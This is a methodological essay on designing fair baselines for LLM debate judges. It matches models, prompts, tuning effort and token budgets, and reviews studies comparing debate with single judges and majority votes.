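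A mixture-of-experts model passes each token through only part of its network. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters in total but uses about 3 billion for any one token. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active part largely determines the computation per token. The only safe control for Qwen3-30B-A3B is the same model, because neither an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model nor an ordinary 3-billion-parameter one is a fair match.

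Many recent models have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off, in which the model reasons at length before answering. Reasoning considerably helped the judge that Jayarao and colleagues tested, so the control should use the same thinking setting as the debaters. If the debaters have thinking switched off, a second control with thinking on is worth running. Even without thinking, the debaters write out arguments before the verdict, while a lone judge that must answer in one word can't do anything similar.

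Temperature sets how randomly a model chooses each token. Ji tried four values from 0 to 1 on WiCE and RAGTruth, and accuracy varied by at most two points in no consistent direction, though with only one run at each value. For a single verdict, then, the temperature should match but probably matters little. It matters far more for the sample-and-vote control, because samples at temperature 0 are nearly identical and voting over them adds little. Debaters at temperature 0 can still disagree because their prompts differ. Matching them at that temperature would remove most of the vote's benefit, so the experimenter should choose the vote's temperature separately, on development data that the final test doesn't use.

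Helper models are easy to overlook. Lin and colleagues' pipeline uses one to screen out refusals, a version of *ChatEval* uses one to summarise the discussion, and other systems use them to retrieve documents or extract a score from a long reply. If a larger model does any of this work, the system no longer depends on the small model alone, even if the debaters all run on it. Both the control and the debate should use the helper, or neither should.

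### Teams of different models

When the debaters run on different models, there is no single backbone to copy. The fair comparison is then the strongest member judging alone, because anyone who can run the whole team can also run that model. A common shortcut is to compare the team with the average of its members, which makes almost any team look good. Suppose three models judge correctly 70%, 75% and 82% of the time on their own, and a debate among them scores 83%. The debate is more than 7 points above the average but only 1 point above the strongest member. The experimenter should pick the strongest member on development data, because picking it by test score favours whichever model happened to be lucky.

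The strongest member isn't enough, because models with different training tend to make different mistakes, and a vote can exploit this without any discussion. If the three models' errors were fully independent, a majority vote would be right about 85% of the time:

(0.70 × 0.75 × 0.82) + (0.70 × 0.75 × 0.18) + (0.70 × 0.25 × 0.82) + (0.30 × 0.75 × 0.82) ≈ 0.853.

In this example, the debate beats every member but does worse than the vote. Real models share some errors, so the vote's true score would be lower, and finding it requires running the vote. Since a gain over the strongest member could come from diversity alone, a gain over the vote as well is much better evidence that the discussion helps.

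### Why the control should be small

A comparison with a frontier model (one of the most capable available), such as the one with GPT-4o in the jailbreak tests, is useful to a buyer but can't show what the debate contributed. Only a control on the same small model can show how close that model would have come to the frontier model without the debate.

Small models also make an effect easier to detect. If a lone judge already agrees with the labels on 95% of the items, a debate can add at most five points, and a test on a few hundred items could miss a gain of one or two. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often a judge's verdict on two answers fails to reverse when the answers swap places. The rate was 76.2% of pairs for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and 25.3% for the commercial Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.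 The two small judges clearly have a lot of room to improve, but much of the problem is a preference for one position. A lone judge can reduce this by judging each pair in both orders, so the control needs to do that if the debate does.

A model with more room to improve doesn't necessarily gain more from debate. *Adversarial Multi-Agent Evaluation of Large Language Models through Iterative Debates* (Bandi and Harrasse, 2024) reports that accuracy rose from 80% to 85% with Llama-3-8B and from 85% to 92% with the much stronger GPT-4-turbo. Perhaps a weak model argues badly or is easily persuaded. A null result on a small model is therefore weak evidence of how debate would affect a large one.

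### Equally good instructions

Those gains come from a debate judge called SAMRE (Single Advocate Multi-Round Evaluation), which compares two chatbot answers. Each answer has one advocate defending it. After each round, a judge scores both sides from 1 to 20 on each of six criteria and gives the advocates feedback. The debate lasts up to four rounds but stops early if the judge favours the same answer two rounds in a row. The answer with the higher average score wins. Bandi and Harrasse tested SAMRE on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. It beat a single-judge baseline on all six models they tried, and by a larger margin without the optional jury of extra agents than with it.

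In a January 2025 blog post, *Challenging SAMRE*, Burleigh argued that the baseline was a straw man. Its prompt doesn't clearly mark where most of the inputs begin and end. The model has to add up its own scores, which language models often get wrong. The prompt also doesn't make clear whether the model should reason before it scores or explain its scores afterwards. One criterion rewards an answer for addressing its opponent's points, though the chatbots that wrote the answers had no opponent. Burleigh also objected to comparing several rounds of judging with a single round.

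Some of these faults affect both systems, because SAMRE's judge also uses the 1-to-20 scale and adds up its own scores. The differences between the two prompts matter more. SAMRE's prompt instructs the judge to analyse each argument "meticulously" and justify every score in detail. The baseline's prompt includes the instruction "Don't overthink!" and gives (18, 9) as an example of the final scores, although a total over six criteria can reach 120. SAMRE's example, (95, 87), is more sensible. The criterion about opponents makes sense for SAMRE, where advocates answer each other, but not for the baseline, so copying the debaters' rubric unchanged can itself disadvantage the control.

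Burleigh then ran a test on 300 MT-Bench pairs with GPT-4o mini. The rewritten baseline marks its inputs clearly, drops the criterion about opponents, scores from 1 to 10, and requires a short analysis before each score. A program adds up the scores. The baseline also judges each pair once for every round that SAMRE used on that pair, and its scores are averaged. In the table, Krippendorff's α is a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to κ. MCC (the Matthews correlation coefficient) is the correlation between the judge's decisions and human decisions on whether the first answer is better.

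| Judge | Agreement with people | Krippendorff's α | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 62.8% | 0.321 | 0.417 |
| SAMRE | 67.0% | 0.369 | 0.401 |
| Rewritten baseline | 68.4% | 0.411 | 0.482 |

The rewritten baseline wins on every measure and uses far fewer model calls than SAMRE. In Burleigh's code, each round of SAMRE takes four calls and a debate lasts at least two rounds, so each pair takes between 8 and 16 calls, compared with 2 to 4 for the rewritten baseline. The rewritten baseline's extra calls probably did little, because Burleigh ran everything at temperature 0. Most of its advantage over the original baseline therefore probably comes from the prompt.

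Still, Burleigh's conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The lead over SAMRE is 1.4 points, or about four pairs out of 300, and Burleigh calls several of the differences significant without reporting a significance test. The code also has two bugs. The original baseline's prompt contains the word "question" where the program should insert the user's question, so that judge scored the answers without seeing it, which makes the original baseline look worse than it should. A similar bug kept SAMRE's advocates from seeing their own side's earlier arguments. SAMRE also agreed with people on only 67% of the pairs here, while Bandi and Harrasse report 85% to 92%, so the two set-ups must differ in some important way. The treatment of ties may partly explain the gap, since Bandi and Harrasse's data record only wins and losses.

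There is also a mismatch in the opposite direction, because Burleigh improved the prompt for the lone judge and left SAMRE's as it was. The result suggests that better instructions can help as much as this debate. Finding out whether debate would add anything to the improved instructions would take a fourth run, in which SAMRE's judge also gets the new format.

Burleigh was responding to the 2024 paper, and the baseline prompt and figures in the post match it. Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2026) have since revised the method in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, where SAMRE works under an explicit token budget. They test it on two datasets besides MT-Bench, report Cohen's κ alongside accuracy, hide identities to reduce bias, and include ablations (runs with one component removed) meant to isolate the contributions of debate, aggregation and anonymity. These changes address some of the concerns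 about token use and measurement. However, limiting the debate's tokens doesn't by itself give the single judge the same budget, and the abstract mentions no change to the single-judge prompt, which was Burleigh's main target. Burleigh's figures don't apply to D3, but the objection still does unless the new baseline has a better prompt.

### Rubrics, examples and inputs

A control needs the debaters' rubric, and if the debate includes a step that develops criteria for each item, the control needs that step too. Feng and colleagues tested this step with single judges, asking each to write its own rubric before comparing answers. The share of verdicts that failed to reverse when the answers swapped places fell by 16.1%. The number of verdicts that would have to change for a judge's preferences to form a coherent ranking fell by 11.0%. Both improvements were larger than those from panels of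 several agents in the same study.

Feng and colleagues argue that a judge without a rubric has no fixed standard for a question, so its preference depends on which two answers it is comparing. In a debate, the first agent's message may supply such a standard for every agent that reads it. If so, a lone judge with a written rubric could get part of the same benefit. A more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate, though, since one that always prefers the longer answer is consistent but can still pick the worse answer.

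Worked examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early study of reasoning problems, found that a single agent with a strong prompt performed nearly as well as the best discussion method. Discussion did better only when the prompt contained no worked example. Judging is a different task, but the finding is a good reason to give a single judge one or two labelled examples before crediting an improvement to debate.

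The output scale should match because it affects ties and thresholds. Two answers will often get the same total on a scale of 1 to 5, but rarely on a scale of 1 to 120. If the debaters may abstain or declare a tie, the control should have the same option, and the program should treat both judges' unreadable replies the same way. In Burleigh's code, for example, a reply that the program can't parse becomes a score of 10 to 10. If one format fails more often than the other, that rule makes formatting errors look like errors of judgment.

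The two judges should also read the same material. The simplest way to guarantee this is to prepare each item once, save the result and give the saved text to both judges.

### Equal tuning effort

The effort put into the prompts is the hardest thing to match. Someone who invents a debate judge may spend weeks revising its instructions and then write the baseline prompt in an afternoon.

Ji's experiment gives a rough idea of how much prompt tuning can help. A program examined the panel's failures, rewrote one agent's prompt at a time, and kept the rewrites that helped on a small development set. Ji then tested seven alternatives on 120 new items. The best raised accuracy by 5.83 points, from 53.33% to 59.17%, correcting seven items and introducing no new errors.

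This gain may be partly luck. Its p-value is 0.016, but the rewrite was one of seven alternatives tried, and a Bonferroni correction for seven comparisons raises the p-value to 0.11, above the usual limit of 0.05. Accuracy also varied by about 3.3 points when Ji reran the original prompts unchanged. On the other hand, the same rewrite gained 5.00 points on a second set of 120 items. Ji calls it promising but exploratory, which seems fair.

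The original panel had abstained on all seven corrected items. The rewrite told the sceptic to accept valid paraphrases and inferences, and to reject unsupported claims instead of abstaining. A lone judge could follow the same instructions. If a researcher tuned the panel this way but not the control, the panel could gain nearly six points unrelated to debate. That gain would be larger than the panel's difference from GPT-5 mini on every dataset except VitaminC.

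Better wording has limits too, since 49 of the 120 items stayed wrong under every version of the prompts. A small development set is also a poor guide to which version is best. Two of the rewrites each scored 16 out of 24 on the development items, but their scores on the new items differed by 8.3 points.

Prompt-tuning effort is hard to measure, but an experimenter can count the prompt versions tried and the development items used, and allow both judges the same number of each. A debate with three roles has three prompts to tune, so the fair allowance for the single judge is the total across all three.

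### A parity checklist

Some of these items come from Ji's own list of what a study should publish.

- Run both judges on the same checkpoint at the same numerical precision, and record the exact identifier and the dates.
- Use the same thinking mode and temperature for single verdicts. Choose the vote's temperature on development data.
- Give the control every helper model, retrieved document and reference answer that the debaters have.
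- For a mixed team, run the strongest member alone and a vote over the whole roster.
- Use the same rubric and output scale, with the same options to tie or abstain. Remove wording that only makes sense in a debate.
- Save each cleaned item once and give it to both judges, with the answers in the same order or in both orders.
- Apply the same rules for retries and unreadable replies.
- Allow both judges the same number of prompt versions and development items, then freeze the prompts before the test.
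- Print one fully assembled prompt for each judge and read it, to catch errors such as a missing question.
- Publish the prompts and the verdict on every item.

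## Matching the token budget

Once both judges have the same model and equally good prompts, the biggest remaining difference is usually the amount of computation. An experimenter can measure it in calls, tokens, money or time, and the choice of unit changes how much computation the control should get.

### One debate in six units

For example, three agents who debate for three rounds make nine calls. If each answer takes 300 tokens, the agents generate 9 × 300 = 2,700 tokens. If the item and its instructions take 1,500 tokens, reading them in every call takes 9 × 1,500 = 13,500 tokens. In the second and third rounds, each agent also reads the two other agents' answers from the previous round, which adds 6 × 600 = 3,600 tokens. The debate therefore uses 17,100 input tokens and 19,800 tokens in total.

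A single verdict from the same model costs 1,500 + 300 = 1,800 tokens. The number of single verdicts that cost as much as the debate is

k = N + R / (p + r·a),

where N is the number of calls in the debate, R the number of tokens the agents read from one another, p the length of the prompt, a the length of an answer, and r the price of an output token divided by the price of an input token. Here, k = 9 + 3,600 / (1,500 + 300r). Setting r to 1 counts all tokens equally and gives 11. If output costs four times as much as input, k is about 10. If only generated tokens count, reading is free and k is 9.

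| Unit | The debate uses | Equal control | Side the unit tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 9 | 9 single calls | The judge with longer calls, usually the debate |
| Generated tokens | 2,700 | 9 single calls | The debate, because reading is free |
| Thinking tokens | The hidden reasoning in all 9 calls | 9 calls, or one call with the whole allowance | The debate, because reading and messages are free |
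| Total tokens | 19,800 | 11 single calls | The control, because reading counts as much as writing |
| Price, output at 4 times input | The price of 27,900 input tokens | About 10 single calls | Depends on the price list |
| Wall-clock time | Three answers written in a row | No fixed number | The control, because its calls can run side by side |

The number of model calls is easy to plan before an experiment but is a poor measure of price or computation. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, an early comparison of reasoning methods at equal budgets, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) use calls as a rough guide but prefer total tokens, which track both price and computation without depending on one provider's price list. Counting total tokens slightly disadvantages debates, though, because it gives the messages agents read the same weight as those they write. A model processes its input all at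 once but writes its output one token at a time, so reading 600 tokens is much quicker than writing them.

Matching on generated tokens suits a researcher who wants to know whether a fixed amount of written argument works better as an exchange or as separate verdicts. Matching on thinking tokens suits models that reason at length before they answer, but it leaves out the messages, which are what make the exchange a debate. Matching on price suits a buyer, and matching on time suits someone running a live filter that has to decide within a second or two. With enough hardware, nine separate verdicts take no longer than one, so matching on time doesn't determine how many verdicts a vote should have. It can still determine the length of a single verdict, since a lone judge could write about 900 tokens in the time the debate needs.

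Matching on total tokens and matching on generated tokens give more different results when the item is short. If the prompt is 200 tokens instead of 1,500, a control matched on total tokens grows from 11 verdicts to 16, while one matched on generated tokens stays at 9.

### Repeated input

Most of the input in the example is the same 1,500 tokens, repeated. Inference software can store the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuse them for any later call that starts with the same text. Many providers charge less for the reused part. Wang and colleagues likewise count the input once in their price calculations when a provider returns several samples for one prompt.

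Caching repeated input lets the control take more verdicts within the matched budget. If repeated input were free, the debate would be charged for 7,800 tokens: 1,500 for the item, 3,600 for the agents' answers and 2,700 for generation. The control would be charged for 1,500 + 300k tokens for k verdicts, so it could take 21 verdicts instead of 11. At the four-to-one price, it could take 12 instead of 10. The control gains more from caching because nearly all its input is repeated, while the debaters keep producing new text for one another to read.

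The order of the prompt also affects caching. If each debater's role comes before the item, the prompts start differently and the agents can't share a cached copy of the item. Placing the role after the item avoids this. Since the savings depend on such details, it is best to report new input, reused input and output separately, so that readers can apply their own prices.

A researcher can avoid choosing one unit by running votes of 9, 11 and 21 verdicts, which cover the whole range in this example. If the debate can't beat the vote of 9, it doesn't outperform the matched vote under any of these units. If it beats the vote of 21, it does so under all of them. If it lands in between, the conclusion depends on which unit is used.

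### Caps and actual use

Many studies give each judge the same token cap, but the number of tokens a judge actually uses can be far below it. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, capped three methods at 960 generated tokens per question. The methods were a single answer, a vote over three answers of up to 320 tokens each, and a debate in which two agents gave an opening, a rebuttal and a closing statement before a moderator decided. They ran all three on two 8-billion-parameter models.

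The vote and the debate had equal token caps, but on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts, the vote used a median of 26 to 117 tokens, depending on the model, and the debate used 422 to 518. With the tokens the debate used, the vote could have included at least three times as many answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, the debate scored 43.7% and the vote 40.3%, but Hu and colleagues say that the difference in token use confounds any positive result for debate. With the other model, Ministral 3 8B, the debate scored two points lower than the vote despite using more tokens.

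A cap can also hurt the debate. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the Llama debate scored 60.7% against 83.3% for the vote. The 960-token total limited each debater to 192 tokens for its opening and 128 for its rebuttal, which may be too few to finish the working. A researcher who sees a debate score this poorly should check how many of its messages end mid-sentence.

How the experimenter imposes the limit also matters. A hard cap cuts the model off at the limit, sometimes before it reaches a verdict. A model can exceed a limit stated in the prompt. In an example from *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2024), a prompt with a budget of 50 tokens produced an answer of 86 tokens, and a prompt with an unreasonable budget produced one of 157 tokens. A model can exceed a thinking budget set through a provider's interface just as easily.

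A study should report both the token cap and the number of tokens each judge used. To test whether debate helps, it is better to match judges on tokens used than on the cap, because a control gets no benefit from tokens it never generates. If the control stops well short of the cap, the experimenter can try using the remaining tokens for more verdicts.

### One agent against five multi-agent designs

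Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, ran one of the most extensive comparisons at equal thinking budgets. They counted only the reasoning a model produces before its answer, leaving out prompts and final answers, and set limits from 100 to 10,000 tokens per question. The single agent had the whole budget for one call. Five multi-agent designs divided it:

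- **Sequential:** a planner splits the question into steps, agents solve them one after another, and an aggregator gives the final answer.
- **Subtasks:** agents solve separate parts of the question at the same time.
- **Roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all work on the full question.
- **Debate:** two agents answer, each criticises and improves on the other's answer, and an aggregator picks one.
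- **Ensemble:** several agents answer independently and a judge picks the best answer.

The questions came from FRAMES and the hardest part of MuSiQue, where each answer depends on four linked facts. The models were Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models and two datasets.

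| Thinking budget | Single agent | Single, longer thinking | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 33.7 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 36.6 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
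| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.4 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent has the highest average at every budget except 100 tokens. Debate is the most consistently strong multi-agent design, and the single agent's lead over it peaks at 3 points and shrinks to less than 1 point at the two largest budgets.

At the larger limits, the single agent and the debate also used different amounts of thinking under the same cap. With a cap of 10,000 on MuSiQue, the single Qwen agent used 1,462 thinking tokens on average and scored 27.1%, while the debate used 4,465 and scored 24.4%. The debate therefore used many more thinking tokens to reach the near-tie in the last rows of the table. Raising the cap above about 2,000 tokens made almost no difference to the single agent, because it had already stopped thinking by then.

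Tran and Kiela's intervals don't quite support their claim that, except at the lowest budget, the single agent is always the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best. At 500 tokens on FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.0% with debate (interval 63.2 to 67.6) and 60.0% alone (57.8 to 60.8). On the open-weight models, the single agent beats debate by an average of 5 points at 1,000 tokens and 3 points at 10,000. But on the two Gemini models, it leads by 1 point at 1,000 and trails by nearly 2 at 10,000.

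### The 100-token exception and Gemini's hidden reasoning

At 100 tokens, debate beats the single agent by 8 points. Tran and Kiela discount this because neither system has enough room to produce useful reasoning. Another, simpler explanation for much of the gap is that the budgets weren't equal on Gemini, where debate leads by 14 points. On the open-weight models, where the program could enforce the cap, debate leads by only 2.

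Google describes its thinking budget as a guide, not a hard limit. When the request on FRAMES was 100 tokens, the reported thinking tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 84 for the single agent and 317 for the debate. When the request was 500, the debate's figure was almost the same, at 315. Each call seems to use a minimum number of thinking tokens, so a system that makes several calls uses that minimum several times.

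At high budgets the discrepancy reverses. With 10,000 tokens requested on MuSiQue, the reported count for a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent was 1,687 thinking tokens, but its displayed reasoning was only about 359 tokens long, barely more than the 354 or so at the 1,000-token setting. The visible text may be a summary of longer reasoning, in which case its length is a poor measure of the computation. Either way, an outside researcher can't verify how much thinking took place. Tran and Kiela settled for matching the requested budget, the only quantity they could control. An open-weight model avoids the problem because the experimenter can count every token.

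The longer-thinking version of the single-agent prompt is meant to make the model use more of its token budget. It asks the model to identify ambiguities, propose at least two interpretations and evaluate them before answering. On MuSiQue with a budget of 10,000 tokens, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 33.8% to 36.9%, above the debate's 35.4%. But on FRAMES with a budget of 1,000, it lowered the same model's score from 55.1% to 48.4%, and it usually lowered Qwen's score too. Longer thinking is worth trying as an additional control, but it shouldn't replace the ordinary single-agent prompt.

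The prompts weren't perfectly matched either. The single agent is instructed to be "as succinct as possible", even though its unused budget is a concern. The debate has a more serious handicap because its agents see only each other's final answers, without the reasoning, and the published critique prompt contains the opponent's answer but not the question. Unless the program supplied the question in some other way, the critics had very little information. A debate with full arguments might do better, but it would also take more tokens to read.

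These results all come from question answering. A judge is given the text it must assess, and its typical errors are ones such as preferring the longer answer or judging too leniently, not failing to connect four facts. All the models were also larger than the 14-billion-parameter limit for small judges. The results are a good reason to include a single agent with the whole budget among the controls, but they don't show how it will perform against a debate judge.

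### Can messages add information?

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that a multi-agent system produces from C. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Because M comes entirely from C, the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, gives

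I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

Summarising a document can lose information about the answer but can't create any. An agent that has C could produce the messages M itself and then apply any rule available to a system that sees only M, so its lowest achievable error is no higher than that system's.

The theorem concerns the best possible use of C, and real models fall short of that. They overlook details in long texts, so a message that points to the crucial sentence may help even though the sentence was already in the text. Tran and Kiela acknowledge this limit and tested it by damaging the Qwen model's reasoning text before it answered, comparing the single agent with the sequential design. When they replaced 30% of the text with random tokens, the single agent scored 24.3% and the sequential design 21.7%. At 70%, the single agent scored 20.0% and the sequential design 22.5%. Replacing 70% of the words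 with a mask symbol also put the sequential design slightly ahead. But when they deleted words or inserted irrelevant sentences, the single agent was still ahead at the heaviest setting. Multiple agents can therefore be more robust to badly corrupted reasoning, though a judge that reads an intact item rarely faces such corruption.

The argument is also weaker for debate judges than for pipelines. In many debates, the agent that gives the verdict sees the item as well as the messages, so it has both C and M and loses no information. The theorem then shows only that the messages add no new information about the right verdict. They may still help a fallible model notice what is already there. If the agents run on different models or look up different documents, M no longer comes from C alone and the inequality doesn't apply. The theorem doesn't include the number of tokens, so the comparison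 at equal budgets has to rest on the experiments.

### When reading takes room from reasoning

Another argument against debate does depend on the budget. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, consider agents whose reading and reasoning must fit into one fixed window. If the window holds W tokens, the question takes q, each message from another agent takes m and fixed overhead takes c, an agent in a group of n has

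g = W − q − (n − 1)·m − c

tokens left for reasoning. In the running example, with a window of 2,400 tokens and no further overhead, a lone judge has 900 tokens for its verdict and a debater has 300.

Whether that matters depends on how much room the task needs. Nguyen and colleagues measured accuracy at different reasoning limits and found an S-shaped curve, which they describe as

accuracy = p_max · g^κ / (g^κ + g₀^κ).

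Accuracy is near zero when the token budget is too small to finish an answer, climbs around g₀ at a steepness set by the exponent κ, and then levels off at p_max. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, p_max is 87.4%, g₀ is 256 tokens and κ is 6.9. On that curve, accuracy is about 65% at 300 tokens and reaches the full 87% at 900. A judge's curve would differ, and a short verdict may need very few tokens. The steep climb may also explain the poor results of the arithmetic debate run by Hu and colleagues, where each opening had only 192 tokens.

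Adding an agent therefore has two opposite effects. It adds a vote, which helps less when the agents tend to make the same mistakes, and it leaves the other agents fewer tokens for reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues combine the two effects to estimate the best group size from tests of single agents, without running a debate. They also derive that debate should beat a vote of the same size only if reading other answers raises an agent's accuracy by more than the loss of reasoning tokens lowers it. With the number of reasoning tokens held constant, reading one other answer raised Falcon3-7B's accuracy by 2.3 and 4.1 points on two tasks and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 2.0 and 3.8.

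One study compared votes with debates on five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters and four question-answering tasks. Across 980 combinations of window and group size, the vote did at least as well as the debate in 93%, significantly better in 57% and significantly worse in 0.5%. Votes averaged 69.3% and debates 55.0%, but many of those debates had far too many agents for the window. With the best group size for each window, debates reached 67.8% and votes of the same size 69.4%. In a test with one model and one task, the difference fell below one percentage point at 6,000 tokens and stayed within the noise up to 32,000.

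The window effect is small when the context window has plenty of room, and it disappears if reading doesn't reduce the space for reasoning. A debate over a short chatbot reply fits easily in a modern model's context. The effect matters more for long documents, models that reason at length, and computers with little memory. Even with a large window, the agents' reading still adds to total tokens and price.

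In the same study, Nguyen and colleagues let one agent write a single long answer, with a limit high enough to match the tokens the debate generated. The debate won all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 9.9 points. The single agent typically stopped after about 275 tokens on arithmetic and 535 on harder questions, leaving most of its allowance unused. Voting over answers written without any exchange between agents did as well as the debate. The single agent's loss conflicts with Tran and Kiela's finding, possibly because the smaller models here do little extended reasoning. A control that relies on one long verdict could make a debate look useful when a vote would have done as well, so both belong in the comparison.

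### Debates that stop early

Many debates end when the agents agree, so their cost varies from item to item. Suppose that in the running example 60% of items stop after one round, 25% after two and 15% after three. Those debates use 5,400, 12,600 and 19,800 tokens, and the mean is

0.60 × 5,400 + 0.25 × 12,600 + 0.15 × 19,800 = 9,360,

or about five single verdicts. A control of eleven would cost about twice as much as the debate actually does. The fair match is the mean, and the stopping check belongs in it. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), a language model reads the agents' latest positions after each round and scores how closely they agree, and a statistical rule then decides whether to stop. If such a check reads three 300-token answers, it costs at least half as much as a single verdict each time.

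A debate and a fixed vote can use the same mean number of tokens per item but distribute them differently. The debate uses few tokens on easy items and many on hard ones, while the vote uses the same number on every item. If the debate performs better, the cause could be this allocation rather than the arguments. The control can also adapt to difficulty by taking three verdicts first and sampling more only when they disagree.

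A stopping rule can also affect accuracy directly. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) describes a model trained to decide when a debate should end and what the final answer is. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the full system scored 72.0% with Llama-3.1-8B debaters. It scored 62.0% when the moderator only chose the answer after a fixed three rounds, and 66.2% when it only decided when to stop and a majority vote chose the answer. Every version had the same maximum budget, but again they may have used different numbers of tokens. An experiment that adds a trained moderator to a debate has to separate the moderator's contribution from that of the debate itself.

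Results by difficulty help to show where a debate earns its cost. Hu and colleagues grouped the MuSiQue questions by how far the three answers in the vote agreed. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Answers in the vote | Questions | Vote | Debate | Debate fixes | Debate spoils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 52% | 51% | 17 | 18 |
| Two the same | 99 | 43% | 40% | 14 | 17 |
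| All different | 74 | 16% | 35% | 16 | 2 |

The debate's entire advantage comes from questions where all three answers differ. A vote of three has no majority on those questions, so the comparison is least fair there. With a few more samples, voting might have recovered part of the gain. The pattern can't carry over unchanged to a judge that chooses between two verdicts, because three such verdicts always contain a majority.

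The first row supports stopping when the agents agree, because continuing to debate those questions would correct 17 wrong answers but make 18 right ones wrong. Longer debates weren't a sign of progress either, since debates that ended in a wrong answer used about 15% more tokens than those that ended in a right one.

Researchers should group items by a measure that is independent of the debate under test and applies equally to both judges, such as disagreement among human annotators or among a separate set of single verdicts. If they group items by the round in which the debate stopped, the easy group consists of items on which those agents happened to agree.

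### Curves instead of a single match

Which judge wins can depend on the token budget, so a comparison at only one budget can mislead. In the averages that Tran and Kiela report, debate wins by 8 points at 100 tokens, loses by 3 at 1,000 and nearly ties at 10,000. Plotting accuracy against tokens used for both judges shows all three results and where the lines cross.

Wang and colleagues drew such curves in 2024, mostly for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They allowed about 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, enough for a vote over 20 answers or a three-round debate among six agents. The vote scored higher on all but one dataset, where it did about as well as the other methods. The two methods are identical for the first six calls, because the six agents answer independently in the first round. After that, the vote keeps improving, while the debate's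 gains slow once the second round begins. The debaters' answers also became less varied with each round, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents were settling on shared mistakes. The models are now old, but the same comparison can be run on newer ones.

Curves for a debate judge need few extra calls. In the running example, the researcher can sample 21 single verdicts per item and use them to compute the results for votes of 1, 3, 5, 9 or 11. The debate also yields a verdict after every round if the program saves each agent's current answer. The researcher needs new debates only to test different numbers of agents, and these are worth running because another good design may use fewer tokens than the published one. *HCP-MAD* (2026) reports that using more than two agents sharply increased token use but left accuracy about the same.

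The horizontal axis can show total tokens, with a second plot for price. Nguyen and colleagues recalculated their curves with output costing one to four times as much as input. Cheaper input made larger groups worthwhile at the same cost, as expected when agents process so much input. But for Qwen2.5-7B on one set of difficult questions, a single agent was still best at every price ratio.

The budget is an upper limit, so the control should also be free to use fewer tokens than the debate. More tokens don't always make a better judge, and some prompted judges do better with a short verdict than a long one. If the budget allows eleven verdicts but a vote of five beats a vote of eleven on the development data, the control should be the vote of five. The experimenter should choose the number of debate rounds the same way, within the same budget.

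## Spending the same budget without debate

After fixing the budget, an experimenter has to decide how the control will use it. The usual choice is sample-and-vote, which samples several verdicts from the judge and combines them. The best way to combine them depends on whether the verdicts are labels, scores or choices between two answers.

### Combining independent verdicts

For labels such as safe and unsafe, the control takes the majority verdict. An odd number of verdicts prevents ties between two labels but not among three or more, so the experimenter needs a tie rule, which should be the same for both judges. Ferreira and colleagues, for example, settled ties in favour of whichever answer came first, in both their debates and their votes.

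An experimenter can combine scores by mean or by median, and the choice can change the verdict. Suppose five scores for a possible jailbreak are 4, 4, 7, 7 and 7, on a ten-point scale where 5 and 6 count as suspicious and anything higher as unsafe. The mean is 5.8, which makes the reply suspicious, although none of the five scores is in that range. The median is 7, which makes it unsafe. The mean is better at separating items of nearly equal quality, while the median is less sensitive to one stray score. The experimenter can try both on development data and keep the one that performs better.

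When a judge chooses between two answers, the control should collect some verdicts with the answers in one order and the rest with them swapped. Suppose a judge picks the better answer 90% of the time when it comes first but only 50% of the time when it comes second. If the better answer comes first in half the pairs, a single verdict is right 70% of the time. A majority vote over nine verdicts in the original order raises this to just 75%, because the vote is almost always right when the better answer comes first but still right only half the time when it comes second. If the same nine verdicts are split five and four between the two orders, the vote is right about 92% of the time. A control that never swaps the order can therefore waste most of its votes.

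### What voting can and can't correct

Voting works well when a judge's errors are independent. If each verdict is right with probability 0.7, a majority of three is right when all three verdicts are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

Nine independent verdicts reach 90.1%. But real items differ in difficulty, and a judge that misreads an item once will often misread it again. Suppose that the judge is right with probability 0.8 on 80% of the items and with probability 0.3 on the other 20%. A single verdict is still right 70% of the time, but the vote gains much less:

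| Verdicts | Same 70% chance on every item | 80% easy items, 20% hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 80.4% |
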